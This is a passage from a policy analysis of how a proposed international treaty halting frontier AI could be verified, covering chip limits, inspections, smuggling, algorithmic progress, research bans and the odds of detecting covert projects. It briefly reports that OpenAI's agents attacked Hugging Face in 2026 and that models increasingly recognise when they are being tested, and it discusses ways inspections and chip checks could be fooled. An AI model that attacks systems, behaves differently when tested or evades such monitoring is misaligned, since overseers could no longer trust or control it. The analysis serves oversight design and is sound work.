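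### What the 16-chip limit means

The draft bans any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s outside the monitored facilities. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are linked by very fast connections, or work together on a task. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would break the rule. Very few individuals own that much hardware, so the limit should not affect hobbyists.

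Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's speed as 1,979 trillion operations a second, or about 2 × 10¹⁵, when the chip stores each number in eight bits. In real training a chip spends much of its time waiting for data, so half of that speed is a realistic but optimistic figure. A cluster at the limit therefore does

16 × (2 × 10¹⁵) × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second.

At 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, a run takes about a week to reach 10²² operations, where the treaty starts to require approval and monitoring. It takes about two years to reach 10²⁴, where the ban begins. Someone could secretly do a small run on undeclared chips, but a forbidden run would be so slow that most people wouldn't bother.

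The same calculation gives the times for larger clusters. The last column lists the dates by which Scher and colleagues want clusters of each size to be monitored.

| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10²² operations | Time to 10²³ | Time to 10²⁴ | Monitored by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 17 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 3 hours | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
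| 100 | 28 hours | 12 days | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 10 weeks | 2 years | Year 2 |

For all but the very largest clusters, the dates fall at about the time a cluster of that size could first finish a forbidden run. That is a sensible way to set priorities, but it leaves almost no margin if a search runs late.

The 10²³ column matters because the draft sets a separate, lower limit for further training of existing models. It bans such training beyond 10²³ operations, and 16 chips could do that much in about ten weeks. Users have already downloaded many powerful models, and the 16-chip limit is weakest against a violator who starts from one of them. Scher and colleagues accept that the limit may have to come down, perhaps to eight chips, which would double all the times in the last row. It would also mean finding many more clusters, each of them harder to find.

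A violator could also spread the work over many small clusters. If a hundred groups of 16 chips could train one model together without losing speed, they would reach 10²⁴ operations in about a week, on roughly $50 million worth of chips. The treaty would treat them as one illegal cluster, but inspectors would have to notice that they were working together. The time limit also depends on training methods not improving. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold each year, then after two years 16 chips could match the results of a present-day 10²⁴-operation run in under three months.

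### Telling training from ordinary use

Once the chips are in monitored buildings, inspectors have to know what the chips are doing. Owners could keep running existing models for customers (inference) but could not train large new ones.

Training a model and running it use the connections between chips differently. During training, thousands of chips work out changes to the model and constantly exchange them, which takes enormous bandwidth. When a chatbot answers questions, the data going in and out is mostly text, which takes very little. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and a slow one to the outside, so that each group can run a model but cannot easily join a larger training run. Engineers could do this with small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors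 wouldn't need to read any code.

This is probably the most practical near-term idea, but it was meant to stop much larger runs. A group of 128 chips working alone at half speed would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 90 days. To enforce a limit that low, inspectors would need the chips to be in smaller groups, or some other check on what each group does over months.

One such check is accounting. The owner declares all the work the chips did, and inspectors rerun a sample to confirm it, then check how much chip time is left unexplained. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and a training run of 10²⁴ operations at half speed needs about 280,000 of them, or 4 percent. To rule out such a run, the inspectors must be able to explain at least 96 percent of the time. For 100,000 chips the figure is 99.6 percent, so large sites, though easy to find, need almost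 perfect records.

Inspectors could also try to recognise training from a site's power use or heat, but Scher and Thiergart think this is probably hard when a government is trying to disguise the training. Under the draft treaty, owners must switch off any chips that inspectors cannot check, and inspectors must confirm that the chips stay off.

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new AI than to check that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work. They thought models at the time were not capable enough for this to matter much. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face has weakened that assumption. To check what models do, inspectors would need to see the work itself, which includes company and military secrets.

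### How ready the tools are

On-site inspection is the only tool that governments could use at full strength now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as "currently deployable", though it takes a lot of labour and can't watch a site continuously. Cameras and seals can fill some of the gaps between visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and over 23,000 seals in nuclear facilities. For exported chips, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes video inspection of data centres as relatively established. The paper is about enforcing American export controls, which it says would also be a chance to test methods for a later treaty.

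The draft treaty would let military and intelligence data centres admit fewer foreign inspectors and rely more on automatic monitoring. This makes sense politically, but it puts the weakest tools where a government would most want to hide something.

Checking chips' locations remotely would reduce the number of inspection visits needed. A server at a known place sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that whatever answered is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply but cannot make it arrive early. The weak point is the secret key that the chip uses to prove its identity. If someone extracts the key, another device in the right city can answer while the chip is somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart expect that chips would need better protection against tampering before governments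 could rely on these checks.

A more ambitious idea is to build the rules into the hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a small security processor that would sit with each AI chip and reliably report what the chip has done, or stop it from doing certain things. For example, the processor could record snapshots of the chip's memory or block connections to other chips. The two would share an enclosure, and any attempt to open it would disable the chip.

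China is unlikely to trust a security processor designed in America, and America is unlikely to trust one designed in China. Aarne and Petrie suggest either a joint design in which each side has to justify every choice, or two security processors, one from each side, whose outputs must match before the chip will work. They think doubling the parts might raise the extra cost from something like 5 percent of the chip's price to 10 percent, though these figures are more an illustration than an estimate.

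Inspectors would also have to check that factories build the design correctly. Aarne and Petrie propose testing a random sample of about one device in a thousand, in some cases by taking detailed images of the inside. If a manufacturer slips n altered devices into the supply, the chance that the sample includes at least one is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

which comes to 63 percent for 1,000 devices and over 99 percent for 5,000. That is a good defence against a secret training run, because it would take thousands of chips. It does little against the theft of a finished model. Aarne and Petrie note that one altered device might be enough for that, and the sample would catch a single device one time in a thousand.

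The two sides could also build a data centre that neither controls. Suppose American inspectors want to know whether a Chinese company has trained a forbidden model, but the company doesn't want them to see its code.

1. While the company's chips work, verification hardware turns the code, data and model into a short string of characters, called a cryptographic commitment. The string reveals nothing about the material, but practically no other material would produce the same one.
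2. The inspectors keep the strings.
3. Later the company loads the real material into the shared data centre, where computers check that it produces the same strings. The company therefore can't substitute something harmless.
4. The inspectors' tests run on the material there, including tests that the company hasn't seen. Only the results come out.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that nobody can verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that a few years of serious effort would probably make it possible. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. For example, they assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that governments will want to regulate even their most secret uses of AI.

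Harack and colleagues are much less hopeful about new security features inside AI chips. They say it is infeasible to verify the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip, and that the techniques that might do so would destroy it. A Chinese inspector could therefore never be sure that an American chip has no hidden extra circuit. New features would also take several years to spread through the world's stock of chips. They prefer separate devices elsewhere in the data centre, such as in the network equipment. Older and simpler factories could make these, perhaps with both sides watching, and a focused effort might design and install them within months.

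Researchers have begun to build this kind of device. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a conference paper, proposes a way to record evidence of the data going in and out of a cluster even if the two sides have no processor they both trust. Inspectors still need a way to check that this evidence matches what the owner declared. Harack and colleagues say that the cost and difficulty of using network devices on a large scale are still open questions.

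These estimates come from a small group of people. Aaron Scher and Onni Aarne, who co-wrote the other proposals described here, also co-wrote the Oxford report, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. The estimates also differ in tone. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed needed years of research first, and they called a shared trusted data centre "a tall order". A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on the security features inside chips, which they expected to take two to five more years. Harack and colleagues' estimate of a "few years" starts only when governments begin to pay for the work. A treaty signed before the methods are ready would have to rely on inspectors and on switching off whatever they couldn't check.

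### Smuggling and export controls

The best evidence of how well governments track chips today comes from American export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, but they give no source for the estimate. Even 100,000 H100s could finish a 10²⁴ run in three hours if they were all in one place. The same chips split into groups of 16 would make 6,250 clusters that the draft treaty would not require anyone to monitor.

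The cases that reach court are much smaller. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer, alleging that they had a company in Southeast Asia order $2.5 billion worth of servers and that at least $510 million worth went on to China (AP, *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, counts four cases since November 2025, with eleven people charged and two guilty pleas. EconoTimes counts a fifth in *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). At 2025 prices, $974 million would buy at most about 31,000 H100s. If the estimate by Scher and colleagues is roughly right, prosecutors have found less than a third of the trade, and possibly only a few percent.

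The Super Micro case also shows how an inspection can fail. The FBI says the defendants staged bogus equipment to get through inventory audits. These are allegations, but the method is obvious. An inspector who only counts boxes on shelves can be fooled, so a treaty's inspectors would have to read serial numbers and have the machines run a computation that only real chips could finish in the time allowed.

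In November 2026 the US Commerce Department extended its controls on chip sales to cover chip rentals. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), chips now need a licence if they are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will give a company based in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. That amount is about 758 H100s, or 47 times the 16-chip limit. A Chinese company could rent slightly less than that without triggering the rule and finish a 10²⁴-FLOP training run in about 15 days. The rule is meant to stop the largest projects, and is much looser than a halt would require.

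It also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates. The government blacklisted Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, after investigating for more than two years whether it had diverted chips to China. Malaysia is going further towards a register. Its trade minister said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

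Many chips also reach China legally. The Trump administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to congressional committee figures cited in *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*, a news report reposted by HeadTopics. The number delivered may be lower. Legal sales are much less of a problem for a treaty than smuggling because they leave records of who bought what.

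The smuggling record is a poor guide to how well a treaty would work, though, because the Chinese government has no reason to help enforce American export controls. If China joined a treaty, its police would be looking for the same chips. That would help against private smugglers, but not if the government itself were the buyer.

### Monitoring chips or dismantling the industry

Some critics think a plan that leaves the chips in place is too weak, because a government that decided to break the agreement could throw out the inspectors and use its own data centres. The response window, the time other states have to act before the breakout becomes decisive, would then depend on how long the training takes. Suppose a superintelligence needs 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the limit. A state with a million H100s running at half speed would finish in 12 days, and one with 100,000 would need about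 four months.

If the parties had destroyed the chips and closed the factories that make them, a violator would have to rebuild the industry first. Scher and colleagues think this might take a decade or more, and the work would be easy to notice. Other governments could try diplomacy and then sanctions, and still have years left.

This would be very expensive. At 2025 H100 prices, the 15 million H100-equivalents of January 2026 would be worth nearly $470 billion. That figure is crude because newer chips give more computing power for the money and companies have bought many more since. The world would also lose every AI service that runs on the chips. Scher and colleagues choose monitoring because they believe inspectors can track chips and check their use, but they admit that their balance of cost and safety may not be the best.

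Dismantling also depends on finding the chips first. A government that secretly kept 10,000 H100s would need more than three years for a run of 10²⁷ operations, which would give others some time to discover them. One that kept a million would need 12 days, and everyone else would have destroyed the chips they might have used to respond. So dismantling still requires a register, and it makes mistakes in the register more dangerous.

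A possible compromise is to stop making AI chips and let the existing ones wear out. AI chips typically last only a few years. Scher and colleagues mention a production ban as a fallback if smuggling proves impossible to prevent, and their draft already allows a cap on how many chips factories make each year. Under a ban, existing services could continue for a while, hidden chips would age along with the declared ones, and the time needed for a breakout would grow every year instead of shrinking. This looks safer than unlimited production under monitoring, because the verification tools are far from ready. But China would have good reason to object, since five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power and a ban would preserve that lead until the chips wore out.

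## Limiting research and the spread of models

Limits on chips get weaker every year, even if nobody hides any, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. They do this by improving the models' design, the training data and the training process. This is usually called algorithmic progress, and researchers measure it as the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of ability.

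Suppose the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year. A model that takes 10²⁴ operations today, the most the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows, will take only 10²², the level where monitoring starts, after

log(100) / log(r) years

This comes to about 4.2 years if the compute needed falls threefold a year, and 2.6 years if it falls sixfold.

Models that now exceed the limits would also come to fit under them. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the legal maximum, but an equally good new model would fit under it within 15 months at the threefold rate, or nine months at the sixfold rate. If a superintelligence would take 10²⁷ operations to train with today's methods, a legal training run could produce one after 6.3 years at the threefold rate or 3.9 years at the sixfold rate, whereas Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades.

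### How fast training methods improve

The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a fixed score halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

Later estimates are mostly higher and much less certain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines scores on 38 tests to place 179 models on one scale of ability. It then compares models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama family. Models in the same generation share a training method but differ in size, so the comparison shows how much extra compute improves ability. The paper attributes the rest of the improvement in AI to better methods. Its central estimate is that the compute needed to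 reach a given ability fell sixfold per year, but one generation gave an estimate of fourfold and another twentyfold.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also published the draft treaty. It covers only models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and 60-fold on a weighted average. Its author, Aaron Scher, expected a fall of about 20-fold the following year.

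Anson Ho, who led both earlier studies, reviewed the evidence in a February 2026 article for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He called the evidence "pretty shoddy" and guessed that the rate was tenfold a year.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range | Years from 10²⁴ to 10²² | Years across the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.8× to 5.3× | 4.2 | 2.8 to 7.8 |
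| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 1× to 50× | 2.6 | 1.2 to never |
| MIRI, 2025 | 20× | 2× to 200× | 1.5 | 0.9 to 6.6 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 10× | 2× to 50× | 2.0 | 1.2 to 6.6 |

Three of these four estimates come from the same researcher and his co-authors, so they are not very independent. Ho also reports a criticism of his 2024 method for treating all companies as equally skilled at any given time. After correcting for that, the estimated rate might be as much as nine times slower.

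The highest figures probably overstate the danger to a treaty. Some of the apparent progress comes from distillation, or training a small model on the output of a larger one. Studies usually leave out the compute that went into the larger model, so the small one looks very efficient. Epoch AI points out that distillation helps a small run catch up with an existing model but not surpass it. During a halt, nobody would be training larger models to copy, which would limit how much small models could gain this way.

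Better methods also seem to help large training runs more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the LSTM, an older design, with the Transformer, which today's language models use. The Transformer needed about 6 times less compute than the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. This change of design accounts for 72 percent of the gains the study measured at 2023 levels of compute. That share rests on a long extrapolation, because those levels are about 100,000 times higher than in the largest LSTM experiments.

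If the pattern holds, a cap on compute would itself slow algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which abilities eventually level off once compute stops growing. But people limited to small runs might learn to use them better, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

Other recent work gives lower rates. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds a gain of only about 1.6-fold a year when the data and model size stay fixed. At that rate the fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² would take almost ten years. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools several estimates and finds that the 2024 rate is close to the rate at which better software has cut the cost of running open models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes only a 7.5-fold gain to improvements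 that all developers shared, over a period when frontier training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold.

Nobody can yet say whether the treaty's monitoring line would last one year or ten. Negotiators would be wise to plan for about two, because overestimating how long it will last would let someone train a forbidden system legally.

They could lower the limits each year to keep up, but they would also have to shrink the permitted size of an unmonitored cluster. At the threefold rate, 16 H100s would become about five after one year and less than one after three. Inspectors would then be looking for single chips. If the trend continued, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

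Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' worth of ordinary progress. Inspectors would have little warning of a jump like that. A different kind of AI could bring an even bigger one. People learn from much less data than current models do, which suggests that much more efficient methods are possible.

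### What a research ban would forbid

The draft treaty restricts research as well as chips. It would limit work on methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and on methods for spreading a training run over many small sites. It would also limit work on better AI chips and new ways of making them, since efficient chips use less power and are easier to hide. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal.

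A division of the treaty's technical body would classify restricted research as either banned or controlled, and controlled research could continue under monitoring. Countries would also have to stop people from funding, teaching, publishing or hosting banned work. This rule would cover, for example, a company in one country that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third.

The boundary would be hard to draw. A hospital team that finds a cheaper way to train a model on medical scans may have found a cheaper way to train any model. The draft provides for such accidents by calling on each country to set up a secure way to report and contain them. The closest precedent is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person doesn't work for the government. It is still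 unclear whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine The Progressive from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

Scher and colleagues would also use incentives. In 1994 an international centre began paying former Soviet nuclear scientists to do peaceful work, so that unemployment would not push them towards foreign weapons programmes. AI researchers who lost their jobs because of a treaty could get similar help.

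### Why forbidden research is hard to see

Although a forbidden training run today needs a lot of chips, a forbidden experiment may need very few. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 improvements used in two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much compute each took to develop, based on the papers that introduced them. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100 chips. A quarter took almost no compute, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics that could be tested without training a whole model.

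The experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight chips of the time. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest the treaty leaves unmonitored, could do that many operations in about 40 minutes. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world.

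Barnett's figures are estimates from published records. They leave out failed experiments, most of the later tests at larger scale, and methods that closed companies kept secret. They also cover only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. Including the missing work would raise the figures, but researchers with fewer chips would probably waste less compute.

The compute used to develop a typical improvement was also growing by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If that continued until 2028, a typical improvement would take around 1,000 H100s to develop, and a cap on chips would slow research much more.

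The most important improvements may already need large experiments. A University of Chicago team wrote in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest past advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Many ideas that work in small models fail in big ones. A secret group with eight chips could therefore invent something without knowing whether it would work in a frontier model. To find out, it would have to use a monitored cluster or build a large secret one.

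### Checking on researchers

Fewer people could do this research than could own a few chips. Scher and colleagues counted about 2,700 names on the published contributor lists of six AI models and, after allowing for companies that publish less, estimated that the top companies have around 5,000 technical staff. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and perhaps tens of millions know the basics. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the number of relevant researchers, though it is rough and depends on who counts as relevant.

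Scher then lists 28 checks that governments could use:

- Eight would look for hidden projects, or discourage them. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective of these.
- Twelve would apply to declared organisations, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, that have the skills to break the rules.
- Five would apply to the use of declared chips.
- Three would limit the spread of dangerous models, methods and data.

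Some checks for banned research could start almost at once. Inspectors could interview researchers, and several employees from different parts of a company could sign statements that nobody there was doing banned research. These statements would cost little but would not stop a competent liar. Governments could also station full-time auditors inside AI companies, as the American nuclear regulator has done at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Inspectors could review the code that people run on monitored clusters and look for unfamiliar training methods. These reviews would make it much harder for a secret project to scale up a discovery in the world's largest data centres.

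Other checks need years of work or may never be reliable. An AI system could read a company's code and report only possible violations, which would protect trade secrets, but inspectors would need to know that the system saw all the code and that nobody could trick it. Chips that run only approved models would resemble copy protection on films and music, which has a poor record. Lie detectors are available now, but scientists have not established that they work for screening staff. Testing models for unexplained jumps in ability would give clues at best, because models increasingly recognise tests.

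Scher also expects the law itself to reduce research a lot, because most researchers and investors would avoid something illegal and shameful. He guesses that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative and no measurement supports it. If progress slowed in proportion to effort, a cut to 10 percent would stretch 4.2 years to 42, and the two years in Epoch AI's estimate to 20. Progress would probably slow by less than that, since many researchers today duplicate each other's work. Even so, the ban would not need to catch everyone to cause a long delay.

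### When AI systems do the research

These checks focus mostly on people. If AI systems could do AI research on their own, a secret project would need only chips and a copy of a capable model. Scher notes that AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to find than human experts. Inspection would be easier in one way, though, because monitoring everything an AI does raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring a person.

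It is still unclear how close this is. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* includes a July 2026 analysis of contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The share of working days on which they completed very demanding pieces of code rose from about 2 percent to about 8 percent in a year. That suggests AI is helping a lot, but it is still a long way from doing the research alone.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers whether, if AI took over the research, each improved system would design a better one so quickly that limits on hardware would stop mattering. Ho thinks this is less likely than he used to, because so much past progress depended on larger training runs, but he does not rule it out.

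Scher first suggests preventing such systems from existing. A treaty might allow no more than 5 percent of a model's training data to be computer code and require low scores on tests of AI research. But nobody can currently establish the upper limit of what a model can do, so a low score would be weak evidence that a model can't do AI research.

The draft treaty leaves existing models in use. If these models can already do a good part of the research, inspectors would have to check what people ask the models to do. The inspectors could do that in the declared data centres, but not on the clusters of 16 chips or fewer that nobody monitors.

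### Models that cannot be recalled

The developer of an open-weight model has no list of downloaded copies and no way to switch them off. The parameters of the leading open models take up about one terabyte (Barnett, 2026, *The Closing Window*), which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Barnett calls the release of a catastrophically dangerous model "almost impossible" to reverse.

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it. Sixteen H100s together have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring could hold one of today's leading open models.

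In 2026 Scher estimated that the methods known to the open-source community were perhaps several months behind the frontier. This is a rough judgement about methods, and the gap between open and closed models could be larger or smaller. If that gap is similar, governments would have only months between the first dangerous closed model and a public equivalent.

Keeping a dangerous model private would not fully solve the problem either. Even if a government deleted every copy, its rivals could not confirm that it had. Barnett sees this as another reason to prevent anyone from training such models, though he treats existing models as safe enough to leave running. That assumption is harder to accept now that OpenAI has put GPT-6.2 Astra in its highest risk category for cybersecurity.

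### Theft

A state that lacked the chips or the skill to train a frontier model could steal one. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) explains that anyone with unrestricted access to a model's parameters could easily copy them. The article describes RAND's scale of five security levels for AI companies, which runs from protection against amateur hackers to protection against the best state spy agencies. These agencies can spend years on an operation with more than a thousand people, recruit insiders, tamper with equipment before delivery and read signals from a building's power use.

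No company is likely to meet that standard soon. Scher thinks corporate security is unlikely to withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. Keeping the parameters in a sealed building would help, but companies also want customers to use their models over the internet. Sella Nevo, lead author of the RAND report, told AI Frontiers that there is no reliable way to connect a system to the internet and be sure nobody can extract its parameters. A rival can also train its own model on the original's answers, and OpenAI has suggested that DeepSeek did this. Methods are even harder to protect than parameters, because a valuable training trick may be short enough to explain in a conversation.

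Theft undermines a guarantee because a dangerous model in one country may already be in several. The thief would not have to run a large training computation, so the treaty's main method of detection would miss the theft. The victim might not notice the theft, or might hide it out of embarrassment. Suspicion alone could do damage, since neither the United States nor China could prove that it had not stolen the other's best model.

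### The cost to science and liberty

Under rules like these, governments would interview researchers, keep track of their jobs, inspect their code and approve some of their papers before publication. They could send people to prison for pursuing a forbidden idea. Scher warns that without proper safeguards, governments could use several of his 28 checks for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

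This worry has some historical basis. Until 1996 the United States treated cryptography, which now protects online banking, as a military technology and restricted its use by private companies. A 1951 law still lets American agencies forbid inventors from publishing or even using their own inventions.

Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that a government could misuse parts of their proposed agreement, but they argue that the present course is more dangerous for liberty. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world, with very little public oversight. A halt would give everyone else time to decide who should have that power. The proposal would reduce the risk of abuse by keeping the rules narrow, sharing control between countries and making the process transparent.

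This is a good reply if superintelligence is close and its owners could control it. If it is decades away, researchers would lose real freedoms now to prevent a concentration of power that might never happen. The reply also barely covers how to protect people from their own governments. The United States and China would run the agreement at first, and a Chinese scientist under investigation would have little protection if her government wanted to use the rules against her. An American official in the room might help, but would not protect her afterwards.

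Waiting could make the loss of liberty worse. Today a research ban would directly restrict perhaps tens of thousands of people. If training methods keep improving, a government that wanted the same assurance ten years from now might have to monitor everyone who owns a good computer.

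## Finding a secret project in time

A covert project is a forbidden AI effort hidden from the other parties. Rules on chips and research would make one smaller and slower but not impossible, so the parties also need a good chance, though not a certainty, of finding it. A government is less likely to cheat if its rivals would probably catch it, and the rivals have less reason to race or strike if they expect to learn of any cheating while they can still respond.

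How soon inspectors find a secret project matters more than whether they eventually find it. If a project needs two years to build a forbidden system, inspectors who are certain to find it in the third year will be too late to stop the system from being built. Inspectors who find only half of all such projects, but find them within six months, do far more good.

Finding the project is also only part of the work. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, cites a 1989 American assessment of how to verify START, a treaty limiting American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. The assessment treated collecting information, judging whether the cheating matters, and having countermeasures ready in time as separate tasks. Any one of them can fail even if the others succeed. OpenAI, for instance, had warning signs weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face, but missed them.

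### What each source can show

Chip accounting gives the earliest warning. Inspectors compare the number of chips that factories made with the number that owners declare. They can use a shortfall to estimate how many chips are missing, possibly before anyone has used them, but it doesn't show where the chips are or whether anyone is misusing them. Some will be broken or missing only because of paperwork errors.

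Current accounts of AI chips are unreliable. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's computing power. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 of these. If the best public estimate for one country is this uncertain, an inspector could not tell a real shortfall of 100,000 chips from an error in the records.

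Electricity use can reveal a large site, because a hundred thousand H100s need as much power as a small city. Satellite images can show its construction, power lines and cooling equipment. Neither source shows what the computers are doing, and many legitimate factories also use a lot of power. A site with a few hundred chips would not stand out in electricity data or satellite images.

For these reasons Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, though they would do both. Chips come from a narrow supply chain, while better methods of training across several sites are making a single giant one less necessary. Power records and images are most useful for deciding where to send inspectors. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China could demand a challenge inspection of a site that one of them suspects, and could also choose sites at random. MIRI's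 *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds that evidence at one site may lead inspectors to others.

People inside a project know things that instruments can't detect, including its purpose. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well because governments have long used them and they can help check compliance with almost any rule. The draft treaty would reward and protect researchers who report illegal work. A large operation also needs technicians, and MIRI thinks nobody could be sure that all of them would keep quiet.

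The number of people involved makes a big difference. If each of N people has an independent chance p of reporting the project in a given month, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each person has a one in a thousand chance of exposing the project in a given month, a project of 30 people has a 3 percent chance of exposure each month and a project of 330 people has a 28 percent chance. The one in a thousand figure is a guess, and it would be lower in a country that punishes the families of informers. Exposure would also be less likely if AI systems took over most of the research, because the project would need fewer people.

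Interviews with researchers outside the project can help too. If only a few hundred people in the world can lead frontier research, inspectors can ask each of them, and their colleagues, what they are working on. If nobody can explain an expert's job, inspectors have a reason to look further. The answers are weaker evidence when the interviewee's government is listening.

Spy agencies do not need the suspected country's cooperation. They may learn of a project from an informer or an intercepted message before inspectors notice anything. But showing the evidence may expose the informer, and without it other governments may refuse to believe the accusation, especially if the accuser would gain from it.

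### What a monthly chance of detection adds up to

Suppose all these sources together have a 10 percent chance of exposing a given project in any month. If the months are independent, the chance that the project stays hidden for a year is

0.9¹² ≈ 0.28

or 28 percent. Whether that is good enough depends on how quickly others must act. If they have only 6.9 months, a figure that comes from Gan's model, the project stays hidden for the whole of that time with probability 0.9^6.9, or 48 percent. The parties would miss almost half of all projects.

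To be 90 percent sure of finding a project within 6.9 months, the parties need a monthly chance of

1 − 0.1^(1/6.9) ≈ 0.28

or about 28 percent. For 95 percent confidence they need 35 percent a month, and for 99 percent they need 49. Someone must then still stop the project, so these figures are minimums for a guarantee.

No single source has to be that good. Suppose that whistleblowers and spies each have a 10 percent chance of exposing a project in a month, that chip accounting and the search for suspicious sites each have 5 percent, and that interviews have 2 percent. If the sources are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

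1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 0.28

The detection methods won't be fully independent, because a small project with few chips and few staff is harder to find by every method. The average figure doesn't reflect how much harder such projects are to find.

This also limits how much finding nothing can reassure the parties. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China has a secret project. If monitoring has a 28 percent chance of detecting such a project each month, a year without findings should lower that estimate to less than half a percent. But if half of that 20 percent is for projects that Washington's methods can never detect, the estimate falls only to about 11 percent.

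Monitoring can also raise false alarms. Suppose a country has a 1 percent chance of running a secret project in a given year, and that monitoring catches 90 percent of real projects but also wrongly accuses 5 percent of innocent countries each year. Over 10,000 years, there would be 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 15 percent of alarms would be real. The accused country would need a quick way to clear itself, and the accuser would have to use part of its limited time to check.

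### Why the window shrinks during a pause

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a mathematical model of how the response window changes over time. In the model, two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind, agree to stop making their AI more capable. They continue safety research and keep installing chips, as a country might to serve more customers with its existing AI.

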